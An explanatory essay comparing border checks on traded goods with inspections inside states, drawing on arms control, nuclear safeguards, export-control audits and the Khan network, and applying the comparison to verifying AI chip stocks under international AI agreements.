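# Verifying Goods at Borders and Verifying Activity Inside States: Arms Control, Technology Regimes and AI

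## What separates a check on goods at a border from a check on activity inside a country?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. Governments rely on it in arms control treaties, controls on nuclear and chemical materials, and export rules for sensitive technology. Researchers are now studying how it might work for artificial intelligence (AI). To gather this evidence, officials can check goods as they cross a border, or inspectors can enter a country and check what people there make, hold and do.

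A trade check is any check on goods sent across a border, made when they are licensed, shipped or received, whether officials read the paperwork or open the cargo. For example, a customs officer might compare a crate of machine tools with its export licence. A domestic inspection is any check by another state or an international body on what people make, hold or do inside a state. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil, may send inspectors to count the fuel assemblies in a reactor's storage pool. The term does not cover a government's inspections of its own factories.

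*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting information through cameras, seismographs or people, and verification ends in a judgement about compliance. A shipping record or an inspector's count is evidence that someone still has to interpret. The handbook treats complete certainty as unattainable. Its standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act.

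Most verification begins with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds, makes or trades. In UNIDIR's example, a treaty starts from a declared 35,000 troops and requires a cut of 10 per cent a year. The declaration after one year should therefore show 31,500, and inspectors can check that figure. An export licence application works much the same way. The exporter states what it is sending, to whom and for what purpose, and officials check the statement.

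### Flows, stocks and use

A rule can concern flows (what moves), stocks (what someone holds) or use (what someone does with it). An embargo on missile parts restricts flows. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted stocks by barring both sides from keeping any missiles of the banned class. UNIDIR notes that the negotiators chose zero over a small permitted number partly because zero is easier to verify, since any missile an inspector finds is then a violation.

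Counting items is much less help in checking a rule about how they are used. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium, and takes it out. Every declared item could be in its proper place throughout.

The distinction between the flow of goods and their use only loosely matches the distinction between border checks and inspections, because what a rule covers does not determine where the evidence lies. Under US export rules, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports of sensitive goods, the specific end use of an item may trigger a licence requirement, and the controls on listed military end users extend to transfers within a foreign country. An exporter in California may therefore need a licence because of what a buyer abroad intends to do, and the evidence of what the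 buyer actually does is also abroad.

Violations also differ in kind. One is diversion, which means moving declared or licensed goods to a forbidden place, user or use. Another is making or acquiring goods that a state never declares. Under the IAEA's comprehensive agreements, inspectors try to detect diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Complete shipping records help detect diversion in transit, but an analyst can learn very little from them about goods that a state makes for itself.

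### The stock account

Simple bookkeeping shows how large that blind spot can be. For any countable good, over any period:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses

Losses here include scrapping, accidents and consumption. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* uses the same sum for a single area of a plant. The operator takes the last physical count, adds all increases and subtracts all decreases. The result is the "book inventory", the amount that should be there. Staff then count or measure what is there, and the difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

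MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening count, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the closing count. A plant that opens with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150 should hold 550. If staff find 548, the MUF is 2 kilograms. The handbook treats the MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not as a sign of diversion in itself.

Border records show imports and exports, two of the figures needed to calculate how much of a good a state holds. Suppose a state starts the year with 200,000 AI chips, the specialised processors that run AI models. It imports 50,000, exports 10,000 and makes 100,000 that no outsider knows about.

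| Term | What happened | What an analyst with border records has |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 200,000, from an earlier declaration |
| Production | 100,000 | no figure |
| Imports | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exports | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Losses | 0 | no figure |
| Closing stock | 340,000 | 240,000 |

The analyst misses 100,000 chips, or 29 per cent of the true total, even though every customs entry is correct, so more careful customs work would not close the gap. Chips that fail, by contrast, make the border estimate too high. If the state reports that it has scrapped 30,000 chips, customs officers cannot tell whether they were discarded or hidden.

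In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) identify the same gap in practical terms. They name local manufacture (part of the production term) and the use of older chips (part of the opening stock) as ways to evade an analysis of customs data.

If a state makes none of the good itself and outsiders know its opening stock, the most it can hold is that stock plus imports minus exports, provided that nothing crosses the border unrecorded. Checking trade can then largely replace checking stocks. How often these conditions hold depends on the technology and the country, and they can cease to hold when a new factory opens.

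Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, provide an example of the gap and of an attempt to fill it. For uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, the standard safeguards agreement requires a state to report imports for nuclear use, and exports for nuclear use to states without nuclear weapons, but not stocks. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement based on a 1997 model, also requires reports on the output of mines and concentration plants, and on holdings above certain thresholds, such as 10 tonnes of uranium at one location. The IAEA advises national authorities to collect figures from producers and reconcile production, imports and exports with current stocks, which accounts for everything except losses.

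One advantage of cross-border flows as evidence is that two parties record them, whereas domestic production has no counterparty who might report it. The IAEA matches the shipments one state reports with the receipts another reports, and sends states the results twice a year. If the shipper's figure for a drum of uranium oxide is 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, the 5-kilogram difference goes into the accounts.

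How closely an account can balance depends on the goods. Where a plant handles separate items, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and treats any other figure as a problem to investigate. Accounts of powders and liquids never balance perfectly. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the expected measurement uncertainty is 1 per cent, or 10 kilograms in every tonne. AI chips are separate items, so a full count should match the account exactly, but a full count is difficult to get.

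### Who checks, and with whose consent

At a border, the checker is usually the exporting state, through its licensing office and customs service, or the importing state, through its customs service. A third party, such as a country whose port the cargo passes through, can also check the goods. International bodies sometimes do so too. For example, UNIDIR lists a United Nations mission of 1993–94 whose military observers watched the border between Uganda and Rwanda for military goods.

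Inside a country, the checker may be a rival state, as when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty. It may also be a regional body, such as the agency that Argentina and Brazil set up to account for the nuclear material in both countries, or a global one, such as the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Whoever collects the evidence, the states party to the agreement make the final judgement on compliance, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a report by a panel of government experts.

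A national export control and a treaty both need verification, but only the treaty needs the consent of the states it covers. An export control applies to a government's own exporters and to goods leaving its territory, so the government can refuse a licence or open a crate without asking the buyer's government. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and UNIDIR points out that a verification system cannot legally verify compliance by a state that has not joined. States are also reluctant to give this consent, partly because on-site inspectors will see things unrelated to the treaty.

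The main exception is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose obligations on states that have not agreed to them. It set up inspection bodies for Iraq on that basis. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to run export, border and customs controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An obligation to check trade can therefore come from the Council as well as from a government's own law.

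Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods for verifying AI agreements largely by the consent each requires. They group customs data analysis with satellite imagery, as methods a state can use with little or no access to the suspected country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that country's approval, and tracking or reporting functions built into chips need an agreement that includes the main hardware makers. The sorting seems to understate slightly how much consent trade checks need. Their precedent for customs analysis is Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme for commercial arms sales that includes checks after shipment, and American officials normally need the host government's permission to enter a foreign warehouse.

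### Checks that fall in between

In an end-use check, the exporting state visits after delivery to see whether goods are at the place and with the user named in the licence. For example, an embassy officer might ask a foreign university to show the laser it bought. American usage is broader, and the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General also applies the term to pre-licence checks on foreign buyers.

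An end-use check is based on a trade rule, but it takes place inside the receiving country. Visiting officials see part of the stock and perhaps a little of how it is used, but they check only goods imported under a licence. In the chip example, they could in principle locate all 50,000 imported chips and still learn nothing about the 100,000 made at home.

Portal monitoring is a permanent watch on everything that enters or leaves one facility, without free access to its interior. Under the INF Treaty and the later START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, monitors and their equipment were stationed permanently at missile production facilities. The method resembles a border check on goods because monitors examine the objects that pass in and out, not the work inside. Like an inspection inside a country, however, it needs the host state's consent, since foreign monitors have to stay on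 its territory.

Portal monitoring can also supply part of the production term that is missing from customs records. If all 100,000 unseen chips came from one plant and monitors stood at its gate, the analyst's estimate would rise from 240,000 to the true 340,000. If half of them came from a second, undeclared plant, the estimate would reach only 290,000.

### Objects, activities and information in AI

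An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, and companies usually install such chips in data-centre servers. A cluster is many AI chips linked to work on one computation. Chips and clusters are objects, although a cluster is partly an arrangement that technicians can take apart without destroying any chips. Training and running a model are activities. Training produces the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well, and running it, which engineers call inference, produces its answers. The trained model consists of a file of these numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips. Weights are information, as are the training data and the program code.

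The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, recommends computing hardware as a point of control because it is physical. Governments can measure hardware and restrict who gets it, whereas people can easily copy and share data and algorithms. The stock account therefore fits chips well, but it is less informative about clusters, because a customs record doesn't show whether 50,000 chips ended up in one building or in fifty.

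The account does not record training or running AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats locating chips and verifying how known chips are used as separate problems. Its approach to large training runs begins by locating the chips, but then needs separate evidence of what they are doing.

Adding imports and subtracting exports does not give a country's stock of model weights. A company that sends a copy of its weights abroad keeps the original, so the export does not reduce the stock, and one copy that crosses a border unnoticed can be copied any number of times on the other side.

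## Why do governments accept checks on shipments more readily than inspection at home?

Customs officers open foreign cargo every day, and the exporting countries' governments seldom protest. Governments usually resist much more strongly when asked to let foreign inspectors into a missile plant or a vaccine factory. The most obvious explanation is that inspectors would intrude more on the state they visit.

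Intrusiveness is how much access, secret information and control a check takes from the inspected party. It has at least five parts, which can vary separately. The first is physical access, which covers the spaces inspectors may enter and the things they may handle. The second is the secrets they learn beyond what they came to check. The third is duration, including how often they return. The fourth is who chooses the time and place, because an inspected party that picks the date can clean up the site first. The fifth is cost, including lost production.

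The table scores three checks from 1 (light) to 3 (heavy) for the party under scrutiny. The scores are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Customs inspection | End-use check | Short-notice site visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | 1: cargo and papers | 2: the room or warehouse holding the goods | 3: buildings, records, staff, samples |
| Secrets exposed | 1: what the trader ships, and to whom | 2: some of the buyer's work | 3: other products, processes, defences |
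| Duration | 1: hours or days | 1: usually a single visit | 2: days, with possible returns |
| Who chooses time and place | 1: the trader picks the route and date | 2: the two governments agree a date | 3: the inspectors |
| Who bears the cost | 2: the trader, through delay | 1: mostly the exporting state | 3: the site, through lost work and preparation |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because a high score for secrets alone can make a government refuse. Money probably matters least to governments. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats the budget for inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war, although the cost of inspection may matter to a firm that has to stop a production line.

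Negotiators and legislators can also restrict one kind of access while leaving another broad. Title 22 of the U.S. Code allows inspectors from the chemical weapons treaty organisation to examine records, processes, structures and vehicles at an American plant. They may not examine pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it, and no sample may go to a laboratory abroad.

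### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states pay for arms races when both would be better off reaching the same settlement without the weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, so the harder question is why it doesn't.

Their model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. In each period A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step such as war or counter-arming. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success, but A detects a failed attempt only with probability τ, which is higher when B admits monitors.

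A deal must first be transparent enough to stop B from cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight each side puts on the next period, S is the value a deal saves the two sides, and G is how much better off B would be if armed than if caught. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can withdraw, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected.

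The deal must also be secure enough for B:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what A could expect from a conflict in which it uses information from monitoring. N is B's value once armed, and C is B's value if it shuts the monitors out, tries to arm and fails. The right side is the total value in dispute over time. If the two sides' best alternatives to the deal add up to more than that, no division will keep both in the deal.

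A hypothetical example shows how the conditions can be incompatible. Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1, N = 8 and C = 2.6. The whole dispute is then worth 10, and the second condition fails once W exceeds 6.97. Suppose also that B loses whatever A gains in a conflict from inspecting.

| B's openness | Chance of detection | Detection needed | W (limit 6.97) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20% | 37% | 6.4 | Too little detection |
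| Partly open | 30% | 41% | 6.8 | Too little detection |
| Fully open | 55% | 45% | 7.2 | Too revealing |

The detection needed rises with openness because a stronger A will leave B less in any deal, which makes arming more tempting to B. Intermediate levels of openness also fail if detection and W rise in step between the last two rows. When W reaches its limit, the chance of detection is about 41 per cent, but the deal needs 43. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

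The historical cases fit this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow their progress. The powers did not agree to limits on armies and air forces. Those limits would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

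In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to see presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

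The INF Treaty is an example of how the trade-off between verification and secrecy can ease. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. They later settled on a narrower arrangement that gave inspectors access to one production facility and used a sensor to identify banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones.

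The change came partly from better procedures and partly from Soviet leaders' conclusion that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This suggests that how severe the trade-off is depends partly on who is in power. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

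Coe and Vaynman write about weapons and say little about customs, but their model suggests why governments accept checks on shipments more readily. A state that records its own exports to B has a better chance of noticing that B is arming, but learns almost nothing about B's bases or factories. In the model's terms, τ rises and W hardly changes. The records improve detection only for what B buys abroad.

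### Technologies that make inspection harder to accept

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two measures to examine how the trade-off varies with the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might learn.

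The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so outsiders need to go inside. But an inspector who has seen the whole plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which Vaynman and Volpe think helps explain why so many states accepted IAEA inspection. Warships, by contrast, are easy to recognise, but shipyards hold many other secrets, and governments relied on intelligence instead of visits.

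Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Satellites were in it by the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and so many military and commercial systems depended on satellites that the Reagan administration considered what inspections would reveal an unacceptable risk. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time.

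Vaynman and Volpe also describe the Korean Armistice of 1953, which capped weapons on both sides. As a compromise, inspection teams could verify the numbers only at designated ports of entry. In 1956 the American-led UN Command suspended the teams' work in the South, accusing the other side of bringing in arms through other places.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because distinguishing it from civilian AI may require access to a system's inner workings and much of the economy will use the same methods. But their data set of 24 weapons technologies excludes components such as microprocessors, so it does not test whether states could agree to count AI chips. Researchers developing privacy-preserving checks on computation hope to reduce what an inspector would learn.

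### What the law allows at the border and inside it

Domestic law reinforces these strategic reasons. States broadly accept that each may control what enters and leaves its territory, and national courts often give customs officers powers that other officials lack. This difference is unusually clear in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

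In *United States v. Ramsey* (1977), a customs inspector in New York noticed eight bulky envelopes from Thailand, opened them without a warrant and found heroin. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that border searches are reasonable because they take place at the border, and that officers need neither a warrant nor probable cause (roughly, solid grounds for believing that someone has broken the law). The Court noted that the first American customs act, in 1789, let officers search a ship on suspicion but required a warrant to search a house or store.

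The same principle seems to cover exports. The Justice Department told the Court in a later brief that every appeals court to consider the question had applied the border rule to people and things leaving the country.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. He had no warrant and no complaint against the firm, and its president turned him away. The Supreme Court sided with the firm, partly because inspections without warrants gave officials in the field too much freedom over "when to search and whom to search" (fourth row of the table above).

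The government can meet the warrant requirement quite easily, because it only has to show a judge that it chose the site under a neutral plan, not that it suspects a violation. Closely regulated trades such as liquor and firearms may not get even that protection. In a 1981 mine-safety case, the Supreme Court held that whether inspectors need a warrant depends more on how pervasive and regular the regulation is than on how long it has existed. Congress could therefore make an industry easier to inspect by regulating it closely.

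Inspection by an international body raises the same issue more acutely. A 1991 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency warned that inspections in the United States under a chemical weapons treaty would "pose unprecedented legal difficulties". The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* stresses that many of the sites open to inspection belong to private companies.

Congress responded with rules in the U.S. Code that require officials to ask the owner for consent first. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's*. For a challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The President may also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security.

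A challenge inspection is most useful when outsiders have suspicions but little proof, which is also when a judge may refuse a warrant. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) acknowledged that an inspection might then not go ahead. It argued that the United States would still be complying with the treaty, because the text lets a state take account of its constitutional duties on searches.

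Constitutional law can explain only part of the pattern. The Soviet Union, which had no comparable protection for private premises, resisted foreign inspectors for decades. Secrecy seems to be the more general reason, with the law a further obstacle in countries whose courts can stop a search.

### Two tests

The UN Register of Conventional Arms has no inspectors, so it tests the claim only for declarations. The General Assembly set it up in December 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to the weapons Iraq had bought abroad. The Assembly called on governments to report their imports and exports each year in seven categories, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships, but only invited them to add their holdings and their purchases from domestic factories. Expert groups later discussed giving holdings and national production the same standing as transfers, but could not agree.

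In the busiest years of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, more than 100 governments reported their arms transfers, but far fewer volunteered information about their military holdings and purchases from domestic producers. This supports the claim that governments accept checks on shipments more readily than inspection at home, although they also gain less by hiding a transfer, because the other party may report it. Arab governments objected that the Register was unbalanced. A state that imports its tanks reveals nearly all of them when it reports transfers, while a state that builds its own need not reveal any.

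The second test is the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The chairman's 2001 text, which followed more than six years of negotiation, combined mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it, even with amendments.

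Mahley gave three main reasons. The protocol would not catch cheats, because small, ordinary-looking laboratories can do forbidden work. It would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. It might also weaken the export controls that supplier states coordinate through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement covering chemical and biological materials.

The first two reasons together amount to Coe and Vaynman's impossible case, in which inspection would reveal too little about cheating and too much about everything else. Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, thought a workable level of inspection existed. They said the draft let the host limit what visitors saw, much like managed access in chemical inspections, and that it only had to make cheating riskier and more expensive. Some also blamed the draft's weakness on concessions to American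 demands for less intrusive visits.

The protocol never came into force, so the argument has not been settled in practice. Vaynman and Volpe's coding supports the American side, since they place modern biotechnology in the dead zone. But the Bush administration was sceptical of several multilateral agreements that year, so its judgement of the technical risks may not fully explain its refusal. The third reason is the most relevant to the comparison, because the United States was defending checks on trade while refusing inspection at home.

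### When checks on shipments cause resentment too

At the same talks, Iran and several other developing countries wanted those export controls loosened. They argued that the Australia Group denied them technology for peaceful use that the Convention entitled them to. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement have made similar complaints about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports. In both groups, the suppliers write the rules without giving the buyers a vote.

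Checks on ships at sea can cause still more anger. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port with American advisers present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and China demanded an apology but did not get one. The search covered only cargo, but the United States had forced the time and place on China, so in the table's fourth row it was closer to a short-notice site visit than to customs work.

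A sanctions cordon extends checks on shipments to all of a country's trade. In 2009 the Security Council called on states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo, though inspections on the high seas required the consent of the state where the ship was registered. North Korea said it would treat any attempted blockade as an act of war.

Even allies object when one state applies its export law on their territory. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The European Community said this violated international law. The British and French governments told companies to honour their contracts, and the administration lifted the measures that November.

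The quarrels suggest that governments care at least as much about who controls a check as about whether it happens at a border. Each readily accepts that another state may inspect goods on that state's own soil and under its own law. An importing state, however, may put up with the checks only because it has no other supplier.

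## How well do checks on traded goods detect violations?

Even a check that every government accepts is of little use if officials rarely notice violations. Exported goods usually go through several checks in turn, and officials look at different evidence in each, so goods that pass one may still fail another.

A thermal imaging camera, for example, can help builders find heat leaks and soldiers find targets at night. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Export Controls* (2004) describes how an American firm might sell such cameras to an Indian importer, which then sells them to other Indian companies.

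### The paperwork

The American firm first applies to the Commerce Department for a licence. Officials from several departments review the application and may send someone to check on the buyer before they decide. They can catch a buyer with a bad record or an order that makes no sense for the buyer's stated business. In the fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 70 per cent of applications for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia, compared with 86 per cent for other countries. It attached conditions to 99 per cent of the licences for countries of concern.

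Only exporters who apply go through this review. Citizens Trade Campaign's *GAO Finds Sensitive U.S. Technology Can Be Exported Easily and Legally* (2011) recounts an undercover test in which GAO investigators set up a bogus company and bought triggered spark gaps, which can detonate nuclear weapons, and night-vision scopes. They then successfully mailed dummy versions to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology.

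The buyer may also have to sign an end-user statement. On a form that BIS (2011) included in its rules, the foreign recipient and any separate purchaser sign in ink, and the exporter certifies that nobody altered the form after they signed it. A signature is weak evidence of where the cameras will go, but it gives officials a named person to question if the cameras are later found elsewhere.

During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. In 1951 they began to involve the buyer's government as well, by exchanging import certificates and delivery verifications. CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a confidential American government study, explains that the importer first promised its own government not to divert or re-export the goods without permission. That government then issued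 an import certificate, which the exporter's government received as part of the licence application. When the goods arrived, the importing government issued a delivery verification, certifying that they had come under its own export controls. If no verification came back, the exporting government had reason to ask where the goods were.

Traders forged certificates in the early years, but the study found that governments seemed to have largely ended the forgery by sending copies directly to each other. Goods in transit were a more serious gap. Until January 1955, the CoCom countries had no common basis for stopping embargoed goods that only passed through their ports on the way to the Soviet bloc. They then began to require a certificate showing that the country of origin had approved the destination. About 80,000 tons of embargoed copper reached the bloc in 1951, although some of it may never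 have come under the certificate procedure, which was then new.

COCOM's *Coordinating Committee Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* describes import certificates that lasted six months and covered unlimited quantities. The delegation did not think these certificates put the controls at risk, because delivery verifications still followed as usual.

A delivery verification is evidence that goods arrived, but what happens to them afterwards depends on the government that issued it. A British official told the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, that East European guarantees against diversion were suspect at best, so verification schemes would be of little use there. The American version of the procedure, set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*, was nevertheless still in the regulations in August 2026.

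At the port, the exporter declares the cameras to customs, giving their description, value, destination and customs code. An officer who compares the declaration with the licence can spot an extra crate or a changed address. An exporter who has no licence and calls the cameras "photographic equipment" is much harder to catch, partly because customs codes rarely match the lists of controlled goods.

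Most countries base their customs codes on the Harmonized System, an international classification with more than 5,000 groups of goods, which governments use for tariffs and trade statistics. But control lists usually define goods by technical performance. For example, heading 8471 of the Harmonized System covers data-processing machines from laptops to supercomputers, whereas American controls in the 1990s depended on a computer's speed. The CFEP study noted a related problem in 1955, that the difference between a controlled item and a free one could be a technical detail that the average enforcement official had no training to recognise.

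### Comparing two countries' trade figures

Analysts can also compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, but ordinary trade statistics are much rougher.

Suppose country A records $100 million of computer exports to country B, and B records $90 million of computer imports from A. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, so B's figure should be slightly higher than A's, perhaps $105 million. That leaves an unexplained gap of about $15 million. Some of it may be cargo that left A in December and reached B in January. Some may be goods that A's exporters listed under their first port of call, or that B's officials put under a different code.

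Suppose smugglers divert 200 controlled machines worth $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. An analyst could notice the loss if the two countries' figures normally agree to within 5 per cent, but not if they normally differ by 15 per cent, because ordinary errors could then explain the gap. The comparison works best for goods that have their own code, few traders and a count of units as well as a value. It cannot detect goods that both countries recorded correctly but someone later re-exported under a false description.

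### The odds of opening the right box

Customs officers can open only some of the cargo. According to Citizens Trade Campaign, American enforcement officials told the GAO that searching every package and person leaving the country was impossible.

Suppose officers open a share p of consignments at random, and recognise forbidden goods with probability r when they see them. If a smuggler sends n consignments, the chance that officers detect at least one is:

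1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

If officers open 2 per cent of consignments, they have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of opening at least one of 50 illicit ones. If they recognise the goods in only one in five of the illicit consignments they open, the chance of detecting at least one falls to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.996⁵⁰).

| Share opened | Goods recognised | One consignment | Four | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
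| 2% | always | 2% | 8% | 64% |
| 2% | one time in five | 0.4% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 10% | one time in five | 2% | 8% | 64% |
| 100% | one time in five | 20% | 59% | over 99.9% |

In this model, training officers to recognise the goods every time improves detection as much as opening five times as many boxes. Training is probably also cheaper, at least for a short list of goods.

Detecting a violation is also much easier than stopping the supply. Suppose each of the 50 consignments holds 100 cameras. If officers open 2 per cent of consignments and recognise the cameras in one in five of those they open, they will seize on average 20 of the 5,000 cameras. The 18 per cent chance of at least one seizure might worry a government that has signed a treaty, because one seizure can expose the whole violation. A smuggler who only wants the cameras can accept losing 20. Sending all 5,000 in one consignment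 would cut the chance of any detection to 0.4 per cent, but a seizure would then take all of them.

The formula assumes that each consignment has an independent chance of detection, which is often wrong. If officers at one port in five always recognise the goods and officers elsewhere never do, a smuggler who picks one port at random and sends all 50 consignments through it faces a 13 per cent chance of detection. A smuggler who knows which ports to avoid faces no chance of detection. Officers also choose which cargo to inspect by risk instead of at random, which makes a careless smuggler more likely to be caught but may do little against one whose papers look ordinary.

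### How an end-use check runs

After delivery, the Commerce Department can send someone to check the goods. Most of these visitors are special agents, who investigate export crimes and have police powers in the United States but may not investigate during visits abroad. Their guidelines require them to visit the company. They should inspect the goods or the records of what happened to them, account for the whole shipment, and consider whether the use matches the licence.

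The agents then rate the check. It is favourable if they found the goods in the right place and no sign of a different use, and unfavourable if they found a discrepancy, as when agents went to the address on a licence and found no business there. It is limited if they could account for only part of the shipment, and inconclusive if they could not complete the check.

According to the GAO's 2004 audit, Commerce completed 428 of these visits for the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, or about 6 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the visits involved "choke-point" technologies, which could greatly advance a weapons programme, and Commerce did not choose them at random, so visits were presumably more likely for the goods that mattered most.

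Agents rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, but some of those ratings rested on little evidence. In 62 of the favourable checks, no agent had seen the item. In 104 of the 428 checks, agents visited the importer instead of the company using the goods. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian firm that had bought thermal cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were with staff elsewhere in the country, but the agents rated the check favourable after talking to company officials.

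Recognising the goods was a problem here too. Of the 26 agents who answered a GAO survey, more than three-quarters had no training in electronics, telecommunications, lasers and several other technologies, which together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. Only 5 of the 25 buyers that the GAO contacted had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to follow, and one Indian company provided its sales contract instead.

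The audit also describes a much better check. In February 2003, American engineers spent a day learning about a set of chip-making tools and how to tell whether a factory was using them as the licence required. They then examined the tools in China and concluded the company had complied. This suggests agents' poor results came partly from a lack of preparation, which is easier to fix than a lack of access.

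Commerce put 53 companies on a confidential watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, but its officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit. Commerce objected that the GAO had exaggerated the intended role of these visits in enforcing licence conditions. The GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance described them as the first line of defence after export.

### The Khan network

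Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, built a network of foreign suppliers to equip his country's uranium enrichment programme, then used the network to sell the technology abroad. His last known customer, Libya, ordered 10,000 gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that Khan had to buy or make about a million parts to fill the order.

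Many of the parts came from SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm with about 30 permanent staff. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the staff believed they were making components for the oil and gas industry. They machined aluminium, bought from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, into 14 types of component, and sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

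These shipments would have been hard to detect with almost any of the checks described above. The Malaysian police said the aluminium was not a controlled item, so buying it raised no suspicion. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* disputes this for one batch of high-strength tubes, which it says were on nuclear-related lists. The police may have had some reason to present a local firm as innocent. Comparing trade figures would probably have revealed nothing, because the goods really did go from Malaysia to Dubai before the network sent them on to Libya.

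Opening the boxes might not have helped either. When the Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to the country's nuclear regulator and nuclear research institute, the specialists could not confirm that they came from a centrifuge. The regulator thought they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". An ordinary customs officer would surely have recognised them less often than the one time in five assumed above. Even at that rate, with four shipments and 2 per cent of cargo opened, the chance of detection at each border is only 1.6 per cent.

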